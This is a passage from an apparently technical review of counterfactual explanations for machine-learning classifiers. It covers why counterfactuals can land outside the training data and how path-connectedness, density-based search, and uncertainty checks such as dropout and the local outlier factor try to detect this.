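# Uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection for counterfactual explanations

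## Counterfactual explanations and why the search can leave the data behind

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of an input that a classifier assigns to a different, chosen class. It shows what would have had to be different for a decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions and uses a loan as its standard example. A bank turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and explains that it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without knowing how the model works internally, which may have millions of parameters.

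Counterfactual explanations draw on the work of the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed statements of the form "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case" by looking at the closest possible world in which S holds. Wachter and colleagues adapted this idea by looking for the smallest change to a person's data that yields the desired output. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change before applying again. The last use is called recourse. The search aims for a target class, and a counterfactual is valid if the model assigns it to that class.

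Validity is a weak property because a classifier returns an output for any input. A search for the smallest change that flips the output can stop at an input unlike any in the training data, where no data supports the prediction. Estimates of the model's uncertainty might catch such cases, as might detectors for inputs outside the training distribution.

### The objective

Write $x$ for the original input, $x'$ for a candidate counterfactual, $y'$ for the desired output and $f_w$ for the trained model with weights $w$. Wachter and colleagues look for

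$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The squared term is the prediction loss, which measures the gap between the model's output at the candidate and the output the applicant wants. The second term, $d$, is the candidate's distance from the original input. $\lambda$ sets how much the loss counts relative to the distance. In practice the search solves for $x'$ at one value of $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$. The search adjusts the input while keeping the network's weights fixed, and it can use the same optimisers that train those weights.

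Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of its values from their median), then adding up the results. A one-unit change then adds less to the distance if the feature varies widely in the data, and using absolute values favours solutions that alter only a few features.

The training data directly affect the objective only through that scaling, which is computed separately for each feature. No term depends on whether any real person has had the combination of values in $x'$.

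In the original paper, Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, and searched for inputs with an average predicted grade. With plain squared distance, and race held to one of its two permitted codes, the search moved one student's grade-point average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. Scaling the distance by each feature's spread brought the grade-point averages back into a normal range. For a second model, which scored diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage, they also limited every variable to its range in the training data. Both repairs are sensible, but they too treat each feature separately.

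### An applicant who resembles no one

Suppose every past applicant at a bank had savings equal to income, in some unit, so they all lie on a line in the income-savings plane. The bank's model uses only income. It gives an approval probability of $\sigma(\text{income}-5)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and approves applicants with a probability of at least 0.5. Replacing income in this formula with savings, or with the average of the two, gives the same predictions everywhere on the line, so all three models perform equally well on past applicants.

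An applicant with income 3 and savings 3, written (3, 3), gets a probability of 0.12 and is refused. The nearest point that reaches 0.5 is (5, 3), which is 2 away because it adds two units of income and leaves savings unchanged. The nearest real approved applicants are at (5, 5), which is 2.8 away in a straight line, or 4 when adding the changes in each feature. The search therefore returns (5, 3), which resembles no applicant the bank has ever had. The real applicants closest to (5, 3) in a straight line are at (4, 4), and they get a probability of 0.27 and are refused too.

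Scaling the features doesn't help because they have the same spread. Capping them doesn't help either, because an income of 5 and savings of 3 are each ordinary values, and only their combination is new.

Requiring a higher approval probability makes the problem worse. To reach a probability of 0.99 with the smallest change, the search continues in the same direction to an income of 9.6 with savings still at 3, more than three times as far from the line as before. At (50, 3), the model's probability is only about $3\times10^{-20}$ below 1, even though there are no data nearby.

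Linear models generally become more certain with distance from the decision boundary, even in regions with hardly any data, as Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. A more flexible quadratic model can leave a point undecided where a linear model is confident. Neural networks can also be overconfident, despite their flexibility. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, produce arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. The same paper notes that networks built on radial basis functions give nearly equal probabilities to all classes there. Overconfidence far from the data therefore depends on the model family, but ReLU networks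 are very common.

### Out-of-distribution and implausible

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlikely under $p(x)$, the distribution that produced the training data. Both (5, 3) and (50, 3) are OOD. Plausibility, a closely related property, is how likely a counterfactual is under the data distribution, usually that of the target class. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Key and colleagues, 2021) writes it as $p(x'\mid y')$, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to $p(y'\mid x')\,p(x')$. A plausible counterfactual therefore has to be both a likely input and a likely member of its new class. The paper's example of an unrealistic combination is a house with one bedroom and six bathrooms. An input can also be in-distribution but implausible as a member of the target class, as the refused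 applicant at (3, 3) would be if treated as an approved one.

Nobody knows these distributions exactly, so in practice researchers measure a proxy. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, take the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified training example of the target class, and divide it by that example's distance to its own nearest neighbour in the class. A value near 1 means that the counterfactual sits about as close to the data as the data sit to each other. On a two-feature version of the iris flower dataset, two search methods started from the same flower and ended at values of 0.82 and 12.98. (Laugel and colleagues also propose a test of whether an unbroken path within the class links the counterfactual to real data.)

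Other proxies use density models, outlier scores or the classifier's own uncertainty. A counterfactual that scores well on one can score badly on another.

### The likeness to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Attackers find such inputs by looking for the smallest change that flips the output, and counterfactual methods run the same search. Wachter and colleagues called the adversarial version "a counterfactual by a different name".

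In the loan example, an adversarial attack finds the same point as the counterfactual search. DeepFool, a standard attack, moves the input by $-f(x)\,\nabla f/\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$, where $f(x)$ is the model's raw score. For a linear model, this is the shortest step to the boundary. At (3, 3) the raw score is 3 − 5 = −2 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the step is (2, 0) and the attack reaches (5, 3).

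Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, proved that for models that are linear near the input, the Wachter search coincides with two adversarial attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, at certain settings. They then compared the methods on neural networks trained on criminal justice and census income data. The feature changes made by the Wachter search had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with those made by the two attacks. They also compared a counterfactual method and an attack that both search through a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic inputs, and found correlations of 0.98 and 1.00. Counterfactual methods and attacks therefore still make similar changes when both search near the data, although they arrive at different points than they would without that constraint.

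*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) argues that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in meaning, since people can understand a change in salary but not a change in a thousand pixel values. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) disagrees, arguing that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. For a classifier that is always right, one can still compute counterfactuals, such as the 9 that looks most like a given 3, but there are no adversarial examples because it never misclassifies anything.

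Freiesleben's criterion seems better, but it depends on a true label, which may be unavailable for OOD inputs. The point (5, 3) is sound advice if people with an income of 5 and savings of 3 repay their loans, and an accidental attack on the bank's model if they don't, but the bank's records contain no such people.

Freiesleben also explains why the nearest input of another class is so often unlike the training data. In an image classifier, the training data fill a tiny part of an enormous input space, and the classes lie far apart within it. A point close to the original that the model assigns to another class is therefore much more likely to be unlike anything in the training data than to be a genuine member of that class. He expects less trouble with tables of personal data, partly because distance measures that favour changing few variables often preserve the dependencies between them.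 But this is not reliable, since changing just one of the two features in the loan example breaks the dependency between them.

Researchers disagree on why adversarial examples exist. Some place them in low-probability pockets of the input space or slightly outside the real data. Others, as Freiesleben recounts, trace them to features of the training data that predict the label well but that people do not use. If the second account is right, some adversarial-looking counterfactuals reflect what the model correctly learned, and there is no reason to expect a detector for unusual inputs to flag them.

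### What happens to someone who follows the advice

The borrower is told to raise her income by two units, and she does. If her savings rise as well, as they did for everyone before her, she ends up at (5, 5) and gets the loan, for reasons that were not in the explanation. If her savings stay at 3, the bank may approve her based on a probability that no repayment records support, and she risks taking on a debt she cannot repay. Or the bank may have switched to the model that averages income and savings. That model fits the old data equally well but gives her a probability of 0.27, so the bank refuses her again even though she did what it asked.

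In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) made a more general argument that recourse can do harm. They compared the expected losses of a classifier with and without recourse, and found many plausible scenarios in which recourse makes things worse across the population. Recourse pushes people into regions where the classes are harder to tell apart, so the classifier makes more mistakes. This can happen even where data is plentiful and the counterfactuals are entirely in-distribution.

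For a patient the stakes are higher. One of Wachter and colleagues' diabetes counterfactuals tells a woman that with a two-hour insulin level of 154.3 her risk score would be 0.51. A doctor might be tempted to read such a figure as a treatment target. If no patient in the data combined that level with her age, weight and glucose, the score is an extrapolation, and no one's medical history supports it. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, single out diagnosis and treatment planning as areas where misleading explanations could have dire consequences. (Even a well-supported counterfactual would not show that changing her insulin changes her disease. The method uses no causal model, and Wachter and colleagues say so.)

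Errors of this kind can also go unnoticed for some time. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) describes a hospital whose patients or protocols gradually change, making a model's predictions less reliable. Staff discover the decline only after further harm has built up.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a check that can miss

If we could tell that the model lacks data at a point, we could discard the counterfactual or continue the search elsewhere. This requires separating two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or overlap in the classes. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, describes it as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities. More examples do not reduce it, although measuring an additional feature might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate. For example, tossing a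 coin of unknown bias many times reduces the epistemic uncertainty about its bias, but the aleatoric uncertainty about the next toss remains.

OOD inputs ought to show up as epistemic uncertainty. Schut and colleagues give the reasoning: many different functions fit a finite training set, they have to agree near the data, and they are free to diverge further away. A common way to exploit this is an ensemble, meaning several models trained separately on the same task. With two classes, let $p_m$ be the probability that member $m$ of $M$ gives to the target class. The entropy $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures how undecided a probability is, from 0 bits at certainty to 1 bit at 0.5. Then

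$$\underbrace{H\Bigl(\tfrac1M\sum_m p_m\Bigr)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\tfrac1M\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average of the members' individual entropies. The disagreement is the difference between the two, which is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still treats this decomposition as standard, including for OOD detection.

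Three cases with two members show what it can and cannot do.

| Members' probabilities | Total (bits) | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 and 0.99, far from all data | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the top row, both members give the same uncertain prediction, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. In the middle row, they predict different classes with certainty, so all of it counts as epistemic. In the bottom row, the members extrapolate in the same way, which produces low total uncertainty and no disagreement. This case is dangerous because a check based on either number passes the point as safe.

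The loan example can produce the top row as well as the bottom one. If both members use income alone, each outputs 0.5 at (5, 3), and the decomposition attributes one bit of uncertainty to class overlap, although neither class has any data there. At (50, 3), both make the same near-certain prediction, so the check gives almost no uncertainty.

Ulmer and Cinà proved that something similar happens to ReLU classifiers in general. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear inside each. If one feature is pushed far enough, the input enters a region that it never leaves, where the raw class scores go to plus or minus infinity and the output probabilities approach fixed values. Provided that every feature affects every class score in that region, all the usual uncertainty measures, including disagreement, also approach fixed values. This holds for ensembles and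 for dropout, which imitates an ensemble by switching off random units in one network. The fixed value need not be low, because members that settle on opposite classes keep disagreeing. But the score stops rising with distance, so it doesn't distinguish a remote point from a very remote one, and where the members settle on the same class, it ends up as in the bottom row of the table.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict between ensemble members more than ignorance. A learner that considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, the usual way to represent knowing nothing, scores only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.72 of aleatoric. The learner in the middle row scores a full bit of epistemic uncertainty, even though it has narrowed the possibilities to two.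 When the researchers trained an ensemble to sort rectangles and then showed it random polygons, both components rose, so some of the uncertainty due to missing knowledge was counted as aleatoric.

Much therefore depends on whether the ensemble's members disagree outside the data. If the savings-only model replaces one of the two income models, nothing changes for past applicants. But at (50, 3) the members now output 1.00 and 0.12, and total uncertainty rises to 0.99 bits. Disagreement accounts for 0.73 bits of that, enough to exceed any reasonable threshold. Ordinary training does not guarantee such disagreement. In Ulmer and Cinà's plots on a synthetic two-class dataset, a standard ensemble left large, open-ended regions of constant uncertainty. These were much less apparent in an ensemble trained to encourage its members to diverge.

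## Counterfactuals connected to no training example

An ensemble reveals missing data only where its members disagree. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) proposes a check that needs only the classifier's labels and its training data, not an uncertainty estimate. The check looks for a continuous path from the counterfactual to a training example of the target class along which the predicted class never changes. If no such path exists, the counterfactual lies in a region that the classifier assigns to the target class but that contains no correctly classified training example. The paper treats predictions in such regions as artifacts of the model.

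### Justification and ε-chains

Take a classifier $f$, a counterfactual $e$ and a training example $a$ that $f$ classifies correctly. The counterfactual is justified by $a$ if $f(e)=f(a)$ and there is a continuous path $h$ between them that crosses no decision boundary:

$$h(0)=a,\qquad h(1)=e,\qquad f(h(t))=f(e)\ \text{ for all } t\in[0,1].$$

The path can bend, and apart from $a$ the points on it need not resemble any data. In *Local Post-hoc Interpretability for Black-box Classifiers*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same work in more detail, Laugel (2020) reasons that a user who trusts the model's correct prediction at $a$ can extend that trust along the path to $e$. This assumes that the training labels are correct.

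A black box can only be queried at individual points, so nobody can check a whole continuous path. Laugel and colleagues therefore use an ε-chain, a finite sequence of inputs from $e$ to $a$. Each input lies less than ε from the next, and the classifier puts all of them in the same class. A chain can step over a strip of another class narrower than ε, so ε has to be small.

Checking for chains then becomes a clustering problem. DBSCAN is a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. If its minimum group size is set to two, two points are in the same cluster exactly when an ε-chain of sampled points joins them.

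### Local Risk Assessment

The first test measures how much of the space around an input $x$ consists of unjustified counterfactuals, regardless of the method used to search that space.

1. Find $a_0$, the training example closest to $x$ that the classifier correctly assigns to another class, and take the ball around $x$ that just reaches $a_0$. Since $a_0$ is itself a justified counterfactual, a search for a close one has no reason to go further.
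2. Draw a large number $n$ of points uniformly from the ball, label them with the classifier, and keep those in the same class as $a_0$. These are the candidate counterfactuals.
3. Add $a_0$ and run DBSCAN, with ε set to the largest distance from any sampled point to its nearest neighbour. The candidates in the same cluster as $a_0$ are justified.
4. The other clusters may still connect to a different example, or to $a_0$ by a route outside the ball. Take the next closest correctly classified example of that class, $a_1$, sample the shell between $a_0$ and $a_1$, and cluster again. A cluster that joins up with $a_1$ is justified. A cluster that gains no new points is closed off, and its candidates are unjustified.
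5. Add further shells until every cluster is settled. Any cluster still growing when the training examples run out also counts as unjustified.

An input is at risk if at least one candidate in the original ball is unjustified. Its risk score $R_x$ is the share of these candidates that are unjustified.

Laugel and colleagues illustrate the procedure on half-moons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents. A random forest with only three trees classified 98% of held-out points correctly. Near one input, however, the forest assigned a small square region to the other class, even though the region contained no training examples of that class. A third of the candidates fell in this region.

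The result depends on the sampling. Too few points can miss a small pocket, while a single point far from the rest makes ε so large that everything seems connected, so the researchers average over ten runs. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows with $n^2$ times the number of training examples in the class. In practice, most inputs needed fewer than ten shells. Laugel and colleagues offer the procedure as a diagnostic rather than something to run for every user.

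### Testing what existing methods return

The second test, Vulnerability Evaluation, starts from an existing counterfactual. The ball is centred on the counterfactual and reaches to the nearest correctly classified example of the counterfactual's class. Sampling, clustering and widening then proceed as in the first test, until the counterfactual connects to a training example or the examples run out. Laugel and colleagues applied this test only to inputs with a risk score of at least 0.25.

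The experiments used three methods. HCLS looks within a set distance of the original input for the one with the highest probability of belonging to another class. Growing Spheres looks for the input of another class that is closest by straight-line distance, and LORE looks for the one that changes the fewest features. LORE normally returns rules, so the experiments used a version modified to return single inputs. The classifier was a random forest with 200 trees, except in one run that used a support vector classifier on the Boston housing data. The recidivism data are the criminal justice records published by ProPublica.

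| Dataset and classifier | Share of inputs at risk | Average risk score | Justified: HCLS | Justified: Growing Spheres | Justified: LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 0.41 | 0.05% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Half-moons, random forest | 0.37 | 7.0% | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Boston, random forest | 0.63 | 16.0% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Boston, support vector | 0.29 | 6.1% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
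| Recidivism, random forest | 0.81 | 26.6% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Between 29% and 81% of inputs were at risk. A few small pockets can produce a high share, because an input counts as at risk if it is near a pocket of any size, and many inputs can be near the same one. The average risk scores are much lower.

The share of inputs at risk depends heavily on the classifier. In the two Boston rows, it was 0.63 for the random forest and 0.29 for the support vector classifier. Laugel later compared five classifiers on six datasets and found the same pattern. On German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, the share was 0.93 for both a random forest and XGBoost, which also combines many trees, but 0.27 for naive Bayes. Averaged over the six datasets, the shares were 0.63 for random forests, 0.54 for XGBoost, 0.39 for support vector classifiers and 0.29 for naive Bayes, which was also the weakest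 predictor of the five. Laugel suspects that combining many weak classifiers tends to create pockets.

The evidence against the counterfactual methods is weaker. On the inputs tested, at least a quarter of the candidates were unjustified, so a random pick would be justified at most 75% of the time on average. All three methods did clearly better than that on the Boston and recidivism data. The lowest shares of justified counterfactuals come from the iris data, where the reported figures are hard to reconcile. A single flower with a risk score of 25% in a test set of 45 would raise the average above 0.5%, ten times the published value.

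Laugel and colleagues think HCLS and LORE did slightly better than Growing Spheres because their counterfactuals may lie further from the original input, beyond the nearby pockets. A follow-up by the same group, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (2019), also found that methods can reduce the risk by returning counterfactuals that are less local.

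But moving further away can also mean leaving the data. In the iris example from Laugel and colleagues' workshop paper, HCLS ended far from the data, while Growing Spheres stayed close. The paper's distance ratio was below 3 for 86.7% of the HCLS counterfactuals on that dataset, but around 14 for others.

### Connected and still far from the data

Laugel and colleagues note that some models never produce an unjustified counterfactual. Logistic regression is one such model, because its single flat boundary leaves each class in one connected region. The bank's income model from the previous section is of this kind. Income stays at 5 along the straight line from (5, 3) to the approved applicant at (5, 5), so the model's probability stays at 0.5. The counterfactual (5, 3) is therefore justified, even though it is OOD. The same is true of (50, 3), because every point on the line from there to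 (5, 5) has an income of at least 5.

A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example passes for a similar reason. As a point moves straight towards its nearest example, that example stays the nearest, so the label can't change, however far away the point started.

Unconnected regions aren't always far from the training data. In one of Laugel's plots of the iris data, a random forest assigns one class to a small isolated square inside another class's region. The square is an artifact, but a check on distance to the training set as a whole could easily miss it. The workshop paper therefore scores closeness and connectedness separately. With a support vector classifier set up to overfit, 17.8% of the counterfactuals on two-feature iris data were unconnected.

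Connectedness therefore detects one kind of failure, in which the model assigns a region to the target class but no path within that class links the region to a training example of it. Connectedness is only weak evidence that data support the prediction, because the path can pass through regions with no data.

### What happens in high dimensions

Schut and colleagues considered using this test to evaluate their own counterfactuals but rejected it. They argue that it does not scale to high-dimensional inputs because it requires filling a ball with points. They also doubt that justification corresponds to what makes a counterfactual interpretable to people.

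Laugel acknowledges that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension. Placing a sample within a tenth of a ball's radius of every point in the ball takes at least 100 samples in two dimensions, ten billion in ten dimensions, and $10^{784}$ for a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit. The thesis shows the risk score levelling off as $n$ increases, but on the half-moons dataset, which has only two features. The procedure also keeps $n$ fixed as the shells get bigger, to save memory, so a cluster could stop growing because the samples have become too sparse. The test would then wrongly label it unjustified. Laugel used only numerical features because a continuous path is not properly defined for unordered categories, such as occupation.

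Searching directly for a path avoids filling the ball. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) first tried the straight line between two images with the same predicted label. If the line left the class, they moved its midpoint by the smallest amount that brought the midpoint back in, then repeated the process on each half. They tested this on CaffeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and found a path for all 1,000 pairs in each of three settings. One image in each pair was always real. Depending on the setting, the other was a second real image with the same label, an image of something else altered to get that label, or random noise altered to get it.

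If altered noise connects to real photographs of the target class, a path test will pass it as readily as a realistic counterfactual. This is a bigger problem for the criterion than the amount of sampling it requires. Laugel and colleagues reported that their ongoing experiments suggested adversarial examples satisfy the definition, and the thesis says that the definition was never meant to detect them.

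More recent networks also seem to have connected decision regions, at least between real images. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) studied six ImageNet classifiers, including two vision transformers. They joined four images of each predicted class in a loop of same-label paths and tried to fill the loop with a surface with the same label. All 6,000 attempts succeeded at the resolution they checked, which suggests that these regions have no holes either. Unjustified pockets may be mainly a problem of tree-based models on tabular data.

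### Searching where there are data

Forests allow a fairly direct remedy because they divide the input space into regions with constant output. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, search only the regions that contain actual data points. They did this for speed, since the time an exact search takes grows exponentially with the number of leaves, but the restriction also avoids pockets without training examples. A straight line within the region joins the counterfactual to a real point with the same prediction, so the counterfactual is justified whenever the forest classifies that point correctly.

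In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) consider how dense the data are along the path from the original input to the counterfactual. This path crosses the decision boundary and represents the changes a person would go through. They compare four counterfactuals for one input. A is the nearest and B is well clear of the decision boundary, but both lie where data are sparse. C and D both lie in dense regions. Although C is closer, they prefer D because only D can be reached through dense data. A low-skilled mortgage applicant told to double their salary may face the same difficulty as someone sent to C, because they would first have to gain new skills.

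FACE builds a graph whose nodes are the training examples. An edge joins two examples if they are at most ε apart and the change between them is allowed, which rules out changes such as getting younger. With the settings used in the synthetic experiment, the cost of an edge is

$$w_{ij}=-\log\hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\right)\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert,$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated density at the midpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1. A step of length 1 costs 0.7 where the density is 0.5 and 4.6 where it is 0.01, so a longer route through well-populated regions can be cheaper than a short cut across a gap. The possible destinations are the training examples that exceed a threshold for the model's predicted probability and another for density. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, then finds the cheapest route to them.

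FACE returns only real examples, so it cannot return (5, 3) in the loan case. But it does not check an example's true label, so it could return one that the model misclassifies, which Laugel and colleagues would not accept as the end of a path.

The results also depend on which edges the graph allows. In one version, each example connects only to its $k$ nearest neighbours within the distance limit. On a synthetic dataset, this version found no counterfactual with $k=2$ and a limit of 0.25, a good one with $k=4$ and 0.35, and a bad one with $k=10$ and 0.80. Poyiadzi and colleagues start with strict settings and relax them until a counterfactual appears. On handwritten digits, FACE turned two zeros into eights through a series of real images. These examples illustrate the method but don't measure it against others.

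The graph needs a lot of memory for large datasets. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that the implementation in CARLA, a library for comparing counterfactual methods, needs memory proportional to the square of the number of examples, and the researchers used only a sample of their data. For 100,000 applicants, the implementation would have to store ten billion entries.

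*Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) picks a known counterfactual and builds a path towards it one step at a time, so it doesn't need the global graph. Its strict version requires every point on the line between two steps to exceed a density threshold, whereas FACE checks only the midpoint. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) estimates the density with a Bayesian network, a model of how the variables depend on one another, and adds up the negative log-likelihood along the whole path.

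Other researchers still want counterfactuals to be supported by real examples but don't require a connecting path. Sokol and colleagues redefine connectedness as lying centrally in an area of low epistemic uncertainty, so it depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) credits Laugel and colleagues with a metric that measures the share of a counterfactual's five nearest neighbours in the data that have the desired label. This takes little compute and works in any number of dimensions, but it ignores how far away the neighbours are. If the bank had one past applicant at each whole number from 1 to 10, the point (5, 3) would score 0.4 and the far more remote (50, 3) would score 1. None of the seven widely used metrics in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) tests for a path,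 though they include closeness to the training data and a trust score, which compares distances to the predicted class and to other classes.

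## Four checks tried on handwritten digits

On image classifiers, a path test passes altered noise as readily as real photographs, so a useful check has to measure something else. Delaney and colleagues tried four checks: softmax probability, Monte Carlo dropout, the local outlier factor and the trust score. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. In the first experiment, they gave the network pictures of clothing to see how the scores changed for images that are not digits. In the second, they scored the counterfactuals that three methods produced for digits the network had misclassified.

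They recommend dropout as a fast check for neural networks, and the trust score to measure how well a counterfactual is grounded in the training data. The case for the trust score is weaker than it first appears from their numbers.

### Softmax probability

A classifier computes a raw score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

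The simplest check uses the probability of the target class at the counterfactual as a measure of the model's confidence. But many counterfactual methods already raise this probability during the search, so a high value may only show that the search worked.

The probability can also be high where there are no data, as *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* proves for ReLU networks. As an input is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually enters its final linear region. There, one class's score exceeds the others by a margin that grows in proportion to $\alpha$, unless two classes have identical slopes. With two classes and a margin of $0.2\alpha$, the probability is 0.88 at $\alpha=10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha=50$.

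Temperature scaling is a common remedy for overconfidence. It divides all the raw scores by a constant $T$, chosen so that the probabilities match the observed accuracy on held-out data. With $T=2$, the network in the example still becomes overconfident, but it reaches 0.99995 at $\alpha=100$ instead of $\alpha=50$. With two classes, scaling doesn't change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, so a detector with a suitably adjusted threshold catches exactly the same inputs as before.

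Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested temperature scaling on data that differed from the training data. They rotated and shifted digits, applied 80 kinds and strengths of distortion to photographs, and randomly replaced categories in records of clicks on advertisements. Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated probabilities on ordinary test images, but the calibration error rose sharply as the distortions grew stronger. On the advertising data, it did worse than no scaling. These failures occur because the held-out data used to choose $T$ contain no examples of the shift. Temperature scaling did better when the researchers showed house numbers to a network trained on photographs of objects, producing the least confident predictions of any method.

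The ReLU theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. The overconfidence it describes can still occur with images. On MNIST, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of only 1.5. After the researchers forced the pixels back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the noise images.

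*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class to the network and proves that this class's probability dominates the others far from the data. Adding the class changes the classifier, so the method doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off random units while a network trains, which reduces overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching them off at prediction time and runs the same input through the network many times. This needs no retraining, but the network must have dropout layers. Delaney and colleagues used 100 passes and recorded the mean and standard deviation of the resulting probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$:

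$$m=\frac1T\sum_t p_t,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_t(p_t-m)^2}.$$

A high mean and a low spread count in a counterfactual's favour. The spread adds information when the mean is moderate. If every pass gives 0.5, the mean is 0.5 and the spread is 0. If half the passes give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the mean is the same but the spread is 0.4. For a single class, the two are related by

$$\underbrace{m(1-m)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{s^2}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}},$$

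which does with variances what the ensemble decomposition does with entropies. In the second case, a total of 0.25 splits into 0.16 and 0.09.

The spread therefore cannot exceed $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. At a mean of 0.99, it is at most 0.1, so a counterfactual with a very high mean passes the spread test almost automatically. If the network makes the same confident mistake on every pass, neither the mean nor the spread can be used to detect it.

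*SECURE-AI* (2026) applied dropout with 20 passes to a network that detects coughs. The average entropy of the predictions was 0.451 when the network was wrong and 0.571 when it was right, so on average it was less uncertain about its mistakes. On one dataset, keeping only the half of the predictions with the lowest uncertainty lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it.

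Those errors were on recordings of coughs rather than inputs far from the data, but the evidence on such inputs is also discouraging. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compared dropout with Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, which estimate uncertainty more directly. The Bayesian models' uncertainty rose outside the range of the data and in gaps within it, but dropout failed to capture the increase. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* attributes such failures to the passes being too similar, since they are all variations on one trained network. The size of the estimate also depends on the dropout rate, which developers often choose for other reasons.

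In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, dropout did consistently better than temperature scaling on distorted photographs, though worse than ensembles.

### Local outlier factor and trust score

The other two checks use distances to training examples and need no access to the network's internals.

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. Roughly, it divides the typical distance from the point to its $k$ nearest training examples by the typical distance from those examples to their own neighbours. Delaney and colleagues set $k$ to 10. If training images lie about 1 apart, a new image 5 away from its nearest training images scores about 5. In a sparser region where training images lie 5 apart, a new image at that distance scores about 1. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing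 Flows* (2024), which uses LOF to score counterfactuals, treats values near 1 as normal and values well above 1 as signs of an outlier.

LOF ignores class labels, so an ordinary 3 that the network misclassifies as a 5 gets a normal score, even though it would be useless as a counterfactual for 5. Delaney and colleagues cite this as a reason to look for an alternative.

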